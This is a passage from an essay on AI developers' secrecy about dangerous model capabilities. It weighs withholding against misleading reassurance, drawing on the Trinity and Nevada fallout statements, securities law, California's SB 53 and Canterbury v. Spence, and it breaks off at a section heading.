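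Pozen thinks deep secrets are much harder to defend. Nobody can request a document or bring a lawsuit over a secret they don't suspect exists. The people keeping the secret also get no advice from outsiders, and may talk one another into a mistake. Deep secrets may even leak more readily, because an insider who disagrees has few people to complain to. Pozen gives the example of Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who telephoned the *New York Times* about a secret surveillance programme. Pozen admits that it would be very hard to test whether deeper secrecy leads to worse policy, since any sample would omit the deepest secrets.

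Unraveling makes this problem worse because it affects only secrets that people know exist. A developer that fears what others will infer from its silence therefore has a motive to hide the test as well as the result, which would turn a shallow secret into a deep one. A public rule of silence removes much of that motive. Everyone can know that the developer tests for dangerous biology and never publishes results for particular tasks, and still learn nothing from its silence about any one task.

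Sagar objects that even giving reasons for secrecy can reveal something, and that the government decides how much it can safely explain. The government may therefore give only very general reasons, or none. The objection is weaker against rules that a developer publishes before testing, since these cannot reveal a result it does not yet have. Such rules can still be too vague to help. For example, a rule allowing the developer to withhold "anything sensitive" would let it withhold almost anything and give the public no useful information.

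A secret can be unacceptable even when people know it exists. Condon, a law professor, points out that shallow secrets, whose existence is known, can also conceal illegal conduct. A notice gives people a chance to demand an explanation but does not ensure that they get one.

### When the notice is itself a hazard

Announcing that something has been withheld is safe when attackers learn nothing they did not already expect. Readers learn little, for example, from hearing that a developer has removed the wording of its prompts from a report on biological risk. The notice becomes an attention hazard when it directs attackers to a possibility they might have missed. In the worst case, the dangerous information is that the finding exists at all. If a developer announced that it was withholding a way to make a weapon with a common kitchen appliance, many people would start looking for the method.

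Where the developer puts the notice can matter as much as its wording. If there is no notice, an attacker who has twenty approaches and tries one each month needs ten and a half months on average to find the one that works. If the developer marks a gap only under that approach, he needs one month. If it marks the same kind of gap under ten approaches, the one that works and nine harmless ones, he needs five and a half months on average. The wording has to be true of all ten, so the developer can write "We do not publish details for this task" but not "we removed dangerous details", which would be false of the nine harmless ones. Whether a developer may ever lie to protect a secret is a separate question.

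Pozen accepts that some policies need deep secrecy for a time. He imagines health officials who discover a new virus and do not yet know how severe it is. A warning might help people take precautions, or it might cause panic over nothing. But he questions whether the people keeping the secret are the right ones to decide which outcome is better. He suggests that deep secrecy is less objectionable if the secret-keepers have clear authority, are in a crisis, are pursuing a narrow and uncontroversial aim, and would cause severe harm by speaking. They should also acknowledge what they did as fully and quickly as possible afterwards. A developer that discovers a dangerous technique could meet most of these conditions for a few weeks, but it would hardly have clear authority, since nobody has authorised it to keep dangers from the public.

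When a specific notice would be dangerous, the developer can publish a count instead. If it says that 20 of its 100 models crossed the threshold, without naming them, people learn how common the danger is, which matters to anyone deciding how strictly to regulate. They learn nothing more about any particular model. US surveillance law offered a precedent when Pozen was writing. It entitled the public only to aggregate statistics, while four congressional committees received the secret court's significant rulings.

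Counts can reveal too much as well. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, warned Congress that publishing even one figure for the intelligence budget would start a debate about what it included and why it had risen or fallen, and that this debate would soon expose the details. He had an interest in making that argument, and officials can decline to answer further questions. The danger is greater when the numbers are small. If a developer releases one model in a year and reports one withheld finding, readers can tell which model it concerns. An outside body could avoid this by adding up the counts from several developers and publishing the total once a year.

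Pozen also mentions Sweden's practice of listing official documents in a register, and suggests that even a register open only to officials would make secrets less deep. A developer could keep a similar register for an outside body to inspect, listing each withheld finding and the date on which the developer will tell the public that the finding exists. The public would learn of the decision to withhold too late to influence it, but could still judge it.

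The developer could publish a cryptographic hash of an entry to show later that it wrote the entry at the time. A hash published only after a finding would reveal that there was one, so the developer should publish a hash every month, using a page of random characters as the input when it has nothing to record.

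## Why a hazard may justify silence but not false reassurance

A developer worried about what others might infer from its silence could announce that it tested its model and found nothing, which would be simpler than using decoy gaps and monthly hashes. In the invented laboratory study, this would hide the dangerous task from attackers and stop people from asking about it. It would also be a *reassuring misstatement*, a false or misleading statement that makes a risk seem smaller than the speaker believes it is.

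Many people would accept that an information hazard can excuse silence but never a reassuring misstatement. The second part is harder to defend than it seems, because silence sometimes reveals the secret.

### Withholding, misleading and lying

Suppose the developer wants to hide the uplift from the public. It could publish nothing. It could say "Our model passed every chemical safety test we ran", which is true but lets readers assume that the biological tests went well too. Or it could say that the model gave novices no help.

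In *Lying and Deception* (2010), the philosopher Thomas Carson distinguishes withholding information, which is failing to offer something that would help others form true beliefs, from deception, which is intentionally causing them to have false ones. Carson defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker does not believe but warrants as true, much as a seller warrants a car. The sentence about chemical tests is therefore deceptive but not a lie.

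The philosopher Sissela Bok treats secrecy more leniently than lying. In *Lying* (1978) she starts from a presumption against lying, so every lie needs a justification. In *Secrets* (1982) she makes no such general presumption against secrecy, which can protect a diary as well as a crime, but she is more suspicious of it when the people keeping a secret have power over others. A developer has that kind of power, so it has to justify its silence, but it would need a stronger justification for a lie.

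Misleading someone with true statements is harder to classify than silence or lying. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), Jennifer Saul imagines a man, George, who wants to kill Frieda and cooks her dinner in peanut oil because she has a deadly peanut allergy. When she asks about peanuts, he truthfully answers that he didn't put any in. Saul thinks this is no better than a lie. She allows that the difference between lying and misleading can matter in special settings such as a courtroom, where the opposing lawyer is expected to ask follow-up questions.

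If the developer mentions its chemical tests so that readers will stop worrying about biology, it misleads them as George misled Frieda. It is hard to blame the readers even partly for jumping to a conclusion, because they cannot inspect the tests any more than Frieda could inspect the oil.

### What a false reassurance adds

The hazard comes from true details, which silence already keeps from attackers. Also claiming that the model is harmless usually adds little protection and creates two new harms.

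First, false reassurance leads people to stop protecting themselves. If the developer says nothing about any model, the £10,000 precaution is just worth its price to the hospital in the earlier examples, so any further hint of trouble is a reason to take it. If the hospital believes a false announcement that the model is safe, it will ignore the hint, saving £10,000 but taking on an expected loss of £50,000. Silence also leaves the hospital without a warning, but it does not make the hospital less cautious than it already was.

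The second harm is to trust. Suppose the developer tests 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous, and announces that all 100 are safe. If the public knows that the developer does this, the announcements are worthless, and the chance that any given model is dangerous remains 20%, as it would under complete silence. False announcements can hide more than silence only while people believe that the developer doesn't make them. Once somebody exposes the practice, the 80 true announcements become worthless too.

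Honesty matters more when a real hazard gives the developer good reason to withhold its methods, because the developer is then asking people to accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

### When only a falsehood keeps the secret

The case for lying is strongest when silence would reveal the secret. Suppose rumours regularly circulate that the developer's model has helped turn household objects into weapons, and the developer has truthfully denied a dozen of them. The thirteenth rumour, about a common kitchen appliance, is true. If the developer responds to this one with "no comment", attackers will know that it is true.

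A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, has to compare the harms. If "no comment" would raise the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by 0.2 percentage points, it would cause 20 expected deaths. A false denial would avoid these but lead people to drop precautions that would have saved 5 lives, so it would result in 15 fewer expected deaths than silence. But if there is also a 10% chance that someone exposes the lie, and the public then ignores a later warning that would have saved 200 lives, the lie causes another 20 expected deaths, which makes it worse than silence by 5. If the chance of exposure is only 5%, the lie is better than silence by 5.

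Nobody could tell in advance whether a lie had a 5% or a 10% chance of being exposed. Bok argues that liars tend to underestimate this risk and overlook the damage to trust, which gives even a consequentialist a reason to follow a rule against lying. This argument does not show that every lie told to protect a secret would do more harm than good.

A developer can avoid many of the cases where declining to comment would reveal something by adopting a policy of silence beforehand. If it has never commented on any rumour, declining to comment on a new one reveals nothing. The policy doesn't help a developer that has already answered twelve rumours and wants to stay silent on the thirteenth, or one that has to explain an event that thousands of people saw.

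The developer could also lie to the public and tell a regulator the truth. This is better than lying to everyone, because the regulator can act on the danger and make sure a correction follows. But the appliance's owners still believe something false about their own safety. Telling the regulator helps them only if the regulator can protect them without telling them why.

In an emergency, a false denial might be defensible as a narrow exception if telling the truth would probably lead to an attack, silence would reveal it, the danger will pass within days, and the developer will then publicly admit what it did. The people who hear the denial must also have no useful precaution to take in the meantime. False reassurance rarely meets this last condition, since people mostly ask whether they are safe because they would do something if they were not.

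Even in an emergency, the developer may be able to tell a less harmful lie than false reassurance. A false account of a danger's *cause* can leave people at least as careful as the truth would. For example, the maker of a dangerous appliance could recall it for an invented electrical fault. That lie would still need defending, but it would get the appliance out of people's kitchens.

### Kant and Bok

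In an essay of 1797, Immanuel Kant considers a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is hiding in your house. Kant holds that you have a duty to everyone to be truthful in any statement you cannot avoid making, whatever harm follows. You may stay silent if you can, so Kant supports the strictest form of the distinction between silence and lying.

Few readers have accepted Kant's verdict, because it puts someone else's truthfulness above the friend's life. Kant himself was willing to mislead. When King Frederick William II rebuked him for his writings on religion, Kant promised to say no more on the subject "as your Majesty's most loyal subject". He later explained that he had chosen the phrase so that the promise would end when the king died. If Saul is right about George, that wording did not make the promise much more honest.

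Bok would lie to the murderer. She asks anyone tempted to lie to look first for a truthful alternative, then weigh the reasons on both sides, and finally ask whether they could justify the lie to reasonable people, including those it deceives. She is stricter with governments, accepting only deceptive practices that citizens can debate and agree to in advance. For instance, drivers could agree to unmarked police cars, which would still catch speeders.

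Bok's test matters for developers because their public denials reach residents as well as attackers, whereas only the murderer at the door hears the householder's lie. A resident might well agree beforehand that officials may give a false cause for a recall. But she could hardly agree that they may tell her she is safe when she isn't, because she would then have no reason to believe them when they truthfully said she was safe. Applied to false reassurance, the test therefore comes close to Kant's conclusion, although it allows some cover stories.

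### The cover story for the Trinity test

On 16 July 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb, in a test called Trinity, in the New Mexico desert. The Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb in secret, knew beforehand that it would have to explain the noise. Wellerstein (2011), in *Trinity test press releases (May 1945)*, describes the cover stories that William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter working for the project, had drafted two months before. He wrote versions for different degrees of severity. In the mildest nobody was hurt, while another left space for the names of the dead.

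The mildest version went out. In the text given by Trinity Remembered's *Official Statement*, the commander of the nearby air base said that a remote ammunition magazine had exploded, with "no loss of life or injury to anyone". He added that the weather's effect on gas shells might lead the Army to evacuate a few civilians temporarily. Two days later, General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, wrote in a memo to the Secretary of War (reprinted in Groves's *The Blind Saw the Light*, 2015) that he had ordered the release himself, and that the Office of Censorship had helped him limit the newspapers to the statement and some brief eyewitness stories. According to Business Insider, the *Herald-Post* admitted on 31 August that the statement had duped it.

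The country was at war, the weapon was about to be used, and if the Army had refused to explain so large an explosion, people would have guessed at the cause. A false explanation was probably the only way to protect the secret.

The planners also knew the test could endanger local people. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2024) show that two Los Alamos scientists had warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns. The Army stationed more than 140 men near the test site with vehicles, tents and enough supplies for 450 evacuees for two days. The story about gas shells was meant to explain an evacuation. The Army could have used the same story to tell ranchers to stay indoors and not to drink water that the rain had reached, while still keeping the bomb secret.

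It gave no such advice. Groves ordered the release at about eleven in the morning, some two hours before the radiation monitors decided that the possibility of serious contamination had passed, so nobody could yet know that no one had been injured. A few days later Stafford Warren, a senior medical adviser, told Groves that the dust had been "potentially a very serious hazard" across a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long.

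The medical staff then found a family called Ratliff, two grandparents and a grandson, whom the planners had overlooked. By the staff's own estimate, the family received 47 roentgens of radiation in two weeks, more than thirty times the allowable limit of 1.4. The National Security Archive recounts that staff visited repeatedly and sampled the family's drinking water, but apparently never mentioned a risk to their health. One visit was in November, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima made the weapon public. Details of fallout may still have been sensitive, but keeping the bomb secret was no longer a reason to tell the Ratliffs nothing.

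A franker statement might not have saved the family, since the planners did not know they were there. But the case does show that a cover story can hide the cause of a danger without hiding the danger itself. The project used its story only to hide the cause. The Secretary of War learned of the cover story within two days, but telling an overseer did not help the family.

### Assurances to people downwind of Nevada

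The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the American bomb programme, announced its Nevada tests in a handbill posted near the site on 11 January 1951. Mojave Project's *Downwind Upshot-Knothole* quotes the handbill, in which the commission said that it would not reveal the times of the tests and that health authorities expected "no danger" outside the range.

Keeping the times secret may have had a military purpose, but the assurance had no obvious one. A foreign physicist might have learned something about a bomb's design from exact measurements of fallout, but would have learned nothing about it from an admission that fallout could travel.

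Whether the assurance was a reassuring misstatement depends on what the commission believed. According to the Nuclear Museum, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller concluded at a Los Alamos meeting in August 1950 that the site carried risk but would be acceptable if the bombs stayed below a maximum size and meteorologists chose the dates. The officials behind the handbill may sincerely have thought that such precautions were enough. Even so, they turned a conditional judgement into an unconditional one, and by the museum's account nobody kept strictly to either condition in later years.

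By 1955 the official language had changed. *Atomic Test Effects*, a booklet for people living near the test site, conceded that there would "always remain a possibility" of flash, blast and fallout beyond the site. It called the likely exposure low and offered to help readers reduce it. The tests continued after people had read this, which is good evidence that officials had never needed the 1951 wording to maintain secrecy.

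Other statements from the period were true but could mislead. In April 1955 the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, said that fallout from Nevada had "barely added" to natural radiation, according to the news report *Dangers from Tests*. He was talking about the American people in general, and a national average can be tiny even when a few towns receive many times as much. *Warning Procedures*, written after six years of testing, gives more detail about local exposure. It lists 4.3 roentgens as the highest exposure of any community, at Bunkerville in Nevada, and 7 to 8 for about 15 people at a nearby motor court if they had stayed there indefinitely. But it also claims that measurements of fallout had "confirmed" that the tests caused no illness or detectable injury. Measuring a radiation dose cannot show that nobody has fallen ill, and many cancers take longer than six years to appear.

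Many of the people downwind lived on milk, beef and vegetables that they produced themselves, and they could have used the news when deciding what to feed their children. This weakens the defence that false reassurance spares people fear. Millum (2024) quotes Bok's observation that adults shield children from "frightening news" as naturally as from harsh weather, but the people downwind were adults.

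In the lawsuit that followed, 1,192 plaintiffs blamed fallout for cancers and leukaemia. They complained that the government had failed to tell them about the danger or how to reduce it (Jenkins, 1984, *Allen v. United States*). Judge Jenkins tried 24 of the claims and ruled against the government in nine. An appeals court overturned this result because the law makes the government immune from liability for discretionary decisions (LSU Law, *Atomic Fallout Cases*). The immunity meant the government did not have to pay, but it left open whether officials had told people enough.

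### The half-truth rule

American securities law separates silence from deception in much the same way. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a company that stored fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016, a United Nations body adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for shipping fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. In 2018, Macquarie announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell by about 41%.

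An investor, Moab Partners, sued under a rule that forbids false statements and omissions that make other statements misleading. The judges unanimously held that a half-truth breaks this rule but a "pure omission" does not, even if a separate regulation required the company to disclose the missing fact. They gave the example of a child who ate a whole cake. It is a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and a half-truth if he tells them only that he had dessert.

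Under such a rule, a developer that published nothing about the laboratory study would be withholding information, but one that announced that its model had passed every chemical safety test would be giving its readers false reassurance.

In the same ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that regulators can still punish a company for leaving out what the law requires. The duty to disclose and the duty not to mislead therefore remain separate, and a company can break one without breaking the other. The Court also limited "pure omission" to circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. Silence from a developer that has published a biological result for every earlier model might not meet that condition. The Court did not decide exactly when a statement becomes a misleading half-truth, and the rule protects only people who trade in shares, which leaves out those who live near an attack.

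### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53 comes closer to the subject. Under the text reproduced by AGORA, a developer of the most advanced models may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, and it is not limited to formal reports.

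The statute lets a developer redact a document for reasons that include public safety, but the neighbouring ban on misleading statements has no public safety exception. Its only exception is for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest developer that relied on an absurdly weak test would fail the reasonableness requirement. A developer that lied to keep attackers away might argue that its motive was good, but good faith ordinarily means honestly believing what you say. The statute's list of definitions does not include "good faith", so a court could still have to decide what it means.

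The ban also has limits. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways. One of these is "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. A developer might argue that a rise from 10% to 30% among novices is not expert-level, so the law doesn't cover a false statement about it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine would cost it less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

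The main objection to a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is that it encourages companies to say nothing. A reader made this point in response to tlevin's online post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, arguing that a cautious company will avoid the subject because any remark about it might later turn out to be misleading. Tlevin answered that the exception should protect honest speakers, and that the law requires companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments in any case. The reader was not fully persuaded, because companies don't have to discuss catastrophic risk in blog posts or interviews and so still have an incentive to stay quiet there.

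That incentive is real, although the small fine weakens it. But the ban does not discourage all remarks equally. An executive who says she is worried about her company's model, and has grounds for it, can rely on the exception. A casual assurance that the model is perfectly safe is riskier for her, and the public loses little if she doesn't give it. Every rule against deception makes silence relatively more attractive, and legislators can correct for this by requiring companies to speak. If companies were allowed to mislead, they would make more statements, but people would have less reason to believe any of them.

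### The test of the misled reader

A redacted report can deceive even if every remaining sentence is true. One way to check is to ask whether reading the removed passage would change a reader's view of how large the danger is. Suppose the passage describes a technique through which the model gives novices real help. The redaction is honest if the published version already led readers to believe that the model gives such help, but misleading if it led them to conclude that it doesn't.

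The phrase "no evidence of" often fails this test. Suppose the developer had run its study with only ten novices in each group, and the model really does raise the chance of success from 10% to 30%. By the usual statistical standard, a study of that size would miss the difference about 94% of the time. The developer could nearly always truthfully write "We found no evidence of uplift", but a reader who learned the group size would have good reason to complain. The developer could instead write that its study found no significant uplift but was too small to detect even a threefold increase. That wording would not help an attacker. If the developer had not looked for uplift at all, it should say so.

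"Low risk" can mislead for other reasons. The rating may depend on something in the removed passage, such as a filter that missed 140 of 200 dangerous exchanges. It may describe an average, as Strauss's remark did, while some group faces a much higher risk. Or the developer and the reader may mean different things by "low". A 0.1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people sounds small but amounts to 10 expected deaths. The developer can usually prevent these misunderstandings by giving the number, saying whose risk it describes, and naming the safeguards the rating depends on.

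Sometimes the honest version would be hazardous, for instance if it showed attackers that a particular filter doesn't work. The developer should then remove both the passage and the reassuring phrase, and say that it does not publish a rating for this task, so that readers get less information but nothing false.

The developer's own staff are poor judges of whether the public version misleads, because they know what the withheld passage contains and cannot easily imagine reading the report without it. A better method is to give the public version to someone who has not seen the passage, ask them to write down how dangerous they think the model is and why, and only then show them the passage. If it shows that the filter fails and the reader wrote that the filter works, the developer should change the wording that misled them.

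## The developer as judge of its own withholding

The staff who redact a report are poor judges of whether it misleads. They are also badly placed to decide whether to redact it, because their employer has a stake in the decision. News that a model triples a novice's chances of completing a dangerous task could put off customers and attract regulators. The developer avoids both if it decides that the news is too hazardous to publish.

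### Bias without bad faith

In 1993, Dennis Thompson, the political theorist who recommended publicity about secrecy, defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to have undue influence on professional judgement about a primary one. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's health, and a secondary interest might be the fee. Wanting the fee is usually not wrong. The definition describes the doctor's situation, so it applies to honest doctors too.

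In *Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, the philosopher Michael Davis says the harm is the loss of independent judgement. He discusses an engineer who has applied for a grant from a committee she sits on. She may judge rival proposals too harshly without intending or noticing it, or she may try so hard to be fair that she judges them too leniently. Davis writes, "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve."

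A developer that withholds a finding "to protect the public" claims to be judging on the public's behalf, and that claim brings it under the definition of a conflict of interest, even though everyone expects a company to pursue its own profit. Davis lets a person with a conflict carry on if the people they serve know about it and agree, and if the arrangement would not bring the profession into disrepute. Residents cannot agree to a particular act of withholding without learning what it hides, but they could agree beforehand to rules about who decides what to withhold.

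*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people with a conflict of interest know that they are biased. In the study, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. The half told that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the half told that an outside investor had hired them. This difference was statistically significant, but a similar difference in how the two groups valued the items was not.

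In a second experiment, members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a company. Each gave a public valuation and a private one that only the experimenter saw. The private valuation earned them $3 if it came close to the view of impartial experts, so anyone who knew that their public figure was slanted had a reason to correct it in private. The public and private judgements were consistent, which suggests that people believed their own slanted figures. Three dollars is a small reward for honesty, and the auditors had no real client, so the experiments give little indication of how large the bias would be in a company with billions at stake.

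Even a modest bias can reverse the decision when the expected harms and benefits of publishing are close. In the earlier example, publishing the technique added 20 expected deaths and prevented 30. Suppose the developer's staff unknowingly skew each estimate by a quarter in the company's favor. They then expect publishing to add 25 deaths and prevent 22.5, so they keep the technique secret. No outsider could show that either estimate was unreasonable.

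### Four reasons for the same omission

Suppose the developer removes its whole chapter on the failed safeguard. Attackers lose a hint about how to get past the filter. Rivals also lose a description of a filter that was expensive to build, customers do not learn that it missed 140 of 200 dangerous exchanges, and a lawyer who sues after an attack has no document showing when the company knew. Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons led to the removal. The developer may not know either, because a manager who wants the chapter gone for the other three reasons is unlikely to look for weaknesses in the security argument.

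Outsiders can get some evidence of why a developer withholds information from how it treats facts that are embarrassing but useless to attackers. The 140 missed exchanges are probably such a fact if everyone already knows that filters miss some exchanges. A developer that publishes the figure but redacts the cause of the failure is acting as if it fears attackers. If it redacts both, it may still fear attackers, but outsiders can't tell from the redactions.

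Companies' public promises often combine safety and commercial reasons for withholding information. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) quotes a commitment that leading AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They promised to be open about their safety measures except where this would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit for society. A company that uses the exception need not say which reason it relies on, and it decides for itself what is out of proportion. The commitment does ask companies to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, the details they cannot publish.

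OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI did publish an extensive *system card*, a document about the model's risks and safeguards, so it mostly withheld information about how to build the model.

Readers could not tell from that sentence how much each reason counted. The next day Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told James Vincent of The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change as models became more powerful (*OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). A transcript from STVP (2024), Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, contains much the same answer to a question about whether safety or money had driven the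 decision.

Vincent also asked whether OpenAI had not disclosed its training data because it feared legal trouble, since many companies had trained models on copyrighted material. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data included no pirated material.

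OpenAI has since become more open about the dangers of its models, though unevenly. In 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, but in 2026 it disclosed Astra's dangerous cyber capabilities before releasing the model. California's SB 53 now requires a transparency report with each new model, so some of this disclosure is no longer voluntary.

### Lessons from tobacco, drugs and chemicals

Ezell and Bucknall (2025), in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, describe four ways in which companies can keep others from understanding a risk:

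- *Information generation* is influence over what research happens and how. The laboratory developer could test ten novices where it needed a thousand.
- *Information visibility* is control over who sees the results, including people inside the company. The developer could keep the transcripts from its own safety staff.
- *Perceived credibility* concerns how far people trust the evidence. The developer could dismiss an outside study because its testers did not know the best technique, which the developer itself had kept secret.
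- *Information acknowledgment* is about whether the company recognises the risk. The developer could avoid ever writing down that the model gives real help.

These categories come from the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. Cigarette makers paid for research while publicly disputing that smoking caused cancer, drug companies left unfavourable trials unpublished, and chemical makers kept evidence of toxicity from regulators.

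An AI developer has an excuse for secrecy that a cigarette maker lacked. Disclosing a jailbreak or a laboratory technique might help a murderer, which nobody could claim about evidence on lung cancer. Secrecy is therefore weaker evidence of misconduct in AI than in tobacco, and misconduct is harder to prove. The history shows what companies have done when they controlled the evidence about their own products, but not how often AI developers do the same.

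Ezell and Bucknall discuss seven kinds of policy, including protecting whistleblowers, requiring experiments and expanding legal privileges. A company has less reason to avoid testing if it knows a court cannot use the results against it. But the same privilege could also help the company hide the results, so it would make most sense alongside a duty to show the results to a regulator.

### Late and missing safety reports

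*We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests. During those weeks it was unclear whether Google had done any. The article also reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It mentions no information hazard in either case, and OpenAI explained the omission at the time by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A hazard could hardly have justified complete silence anyway, since attackers learn nothing from hearing that a company has tested its model.

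The online post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts of unpublished research. It cites a *Financial Times* report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had grown wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than its rivals. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish work on a problem without a solution. But Leo Gao, who worked there, said OpenAI does publish most of its research relevant to existential risk. The post calls its evidence anecdotal and suggests that ordinary causes such as lack of time probably explain most unpublished safety work.

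Anthropic cited a hazard as its reason for withholding details of the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, and its promise to release the details after the flaws are repaired fits that explanation. Anthropic has also stated reasons for the redactions in one of its reports, so outsiders can count them. When OpenAI first announced its finding about Astra, it gave no scores and did not cite a hazard.

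These cases show that developers publish late, or not at all, for reasons that have nothing to do with attackers. Stated reasons can be false, and a company might keep quiet about a real hazard, but outsiders should not assume a hazard that the company has not claimed.

It is also hard to find out who inside a company makes such decisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

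A company may have such people without mentioning them in its framework, and the criteria cover safety decisions generally, not withholding in particular. Still, a developer could easily reduce its conflict of interest by giving decisions about withholding to someone whose pay does not depend on sales, and it would have good reason to disclose that arrangement.

### The profit in sounding dangerous

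A conflict of interest can also lead a developer to disclose too much, or to exaggerate. News that a model has broken into hardened systems will impress customers who want a powerful one. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, some critics suspected a publicity stunt. *On closed-door AI safety research* mentions two further incentives, the reputation of being "the only safe lab" and the market share that a well-prepared company could win if governments tightened the rules. Both could lead a company to welcome public alarm.

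Appealing to an information hazard makes it easier for a developer to exaggerate its model's capabilities. The developer can announce that the model is alarmingly capable and add that the details are too dangerous to publish, which advertises the model and prevents anyone from checking the claim. The announcement alone may still give attackers the idea, as apparently happened with al-Zawahiri.

False warnings also waste defenders' money, but missed warnings are usually worse. If a model is dangerous, the hospital in the earlier examples can spend £10,000 to avoid an expected loss of £50,000. A missed warning therefore costs it a net £40,000, and a false one costs £10,000. If the hospital gets four false warnings for every true one, heeding them all costs as much as ignoring them all. If the ratio is any higher, it should ignore them.

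Because a developer may overstate risks as well as understate them, outsiders cannot correct for its bias by assuming that things are always worse than it says. They have to look at what the developer gains from each statement. A warning is easier to believe if it hurts the company's business, for instance by delaying a product that customers are waiting for. Even then, doubt remains because restricting a product to a few customers can make it seem more desirable.

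### The doctor's privilege

Doctors have long withheld information about risks on their own judgement, under a doctrine called *therapeutic privilege*. This doctrine is the closest precedent for AI developers' current claim that they may do the same.

In 1959 the neurosurgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk with back pain. Spence did not tell him that about one such operation in a hundred leads to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked if the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralyzed from the waist down. Years later he still walked on crutches. Spence testified that telling patients about the risk was bad medical practice because it might deter them from surgery they needed or upset them so much that the surgery failed.

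The judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) ordered a new trial. They agreed that a doctor may keep quiet about a risk when hearing of it would threaten the patient's well-being, for example by making a rational decision impossible. But they feared that a loose privilege "might devour the disclosure rule itself", so they restricted it:

- A doctor may not stay silent merely because the patient might refuse a treatment that the doctor thinks necessary.
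- The danger has to lie in this patient's foreseeable reaction. There was no evidence that Canterbury was unusually fragile.
- If the patient cannot be told, a close relative may have to be. The judges saw no reason why Spence had not told Canterbury's mother.
- The doctor must produce evidence for the privilege, since usually nobody else has it.
- The final decision about whether the silence was reasonable belongs to the jury.

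The judges also refused to let medical custom set the standard for disclosure, because doctors would then decide among themselves what patients may know. Such a standard could have excused doctors for withholding cancer diagnoses, which the 1961 survey found them reluctant to reveal.

These restrictions apply quite directly to AI. A developer may not withhold a finding because the public might demand stricter rules. It needs evidence that the particular passage it withholds would help an attacker, and it should produce that evidence itself. If it cannot tell the public, it may have to tell a regulator, who takes the place of the patient's mother in *Canterbury*. It cannot justify withholding a finding by pointing out that other developers do the same.

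Doctors' professional rules later became stricter still. According to *AMA: Doctors must tell patients the whole story* (O'Reilly, 2006), the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy in June 2006 that rejected the privilege and required doctors to disclose all relevant information eventually. *AMA Code of Medical Ethics' Opinions on Disclosing Diagnoses to Patients* (2011) describes a conflict between promoting patients' welfare and respecting their autonomy. According to *AMA Code of Medical Ethics' Opinions Relevant to Patient- and Family-Centered Care* (Chaet, 2016), doctors may still delay information that they believe could harm a patient. Under the AMA's current opinion, withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent is unacceptable except in an emergency when the patient cannot make an informed decision. The doctor should then disclose the information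 afterwards. Doctors may therefore postpone bad news, but they may not normally hide that they are doing so.

A developer could object that it has a better reason for silence than the doctor did. Spence claimed to be protecting patients from their own reactions, which is an insulting reason to withhold information from an adult, while a developer that withholds a technique is protecting people from someone else. The objection is fair about paternalism, and it may entitle developers to keep secrets longer than doctors can. But the judges made doctors produce the evidence because doctors had it, and that reason applies equally to developers.

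Lawsuits are a worse remedy for AI than for surgery, though. The D.C. Circuit held that a patient can win only if the hidden risk comes true, and only if a prudent person who knew of it would have refused the treatment. This rule works tolerably well for surgery because surgeons perform many operations and can learn from one another's lawsuits. But when a risk could kill thousands of people at once, someone has to review the decision not to disclose it before the harm occurs.

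### Several holders, or only one

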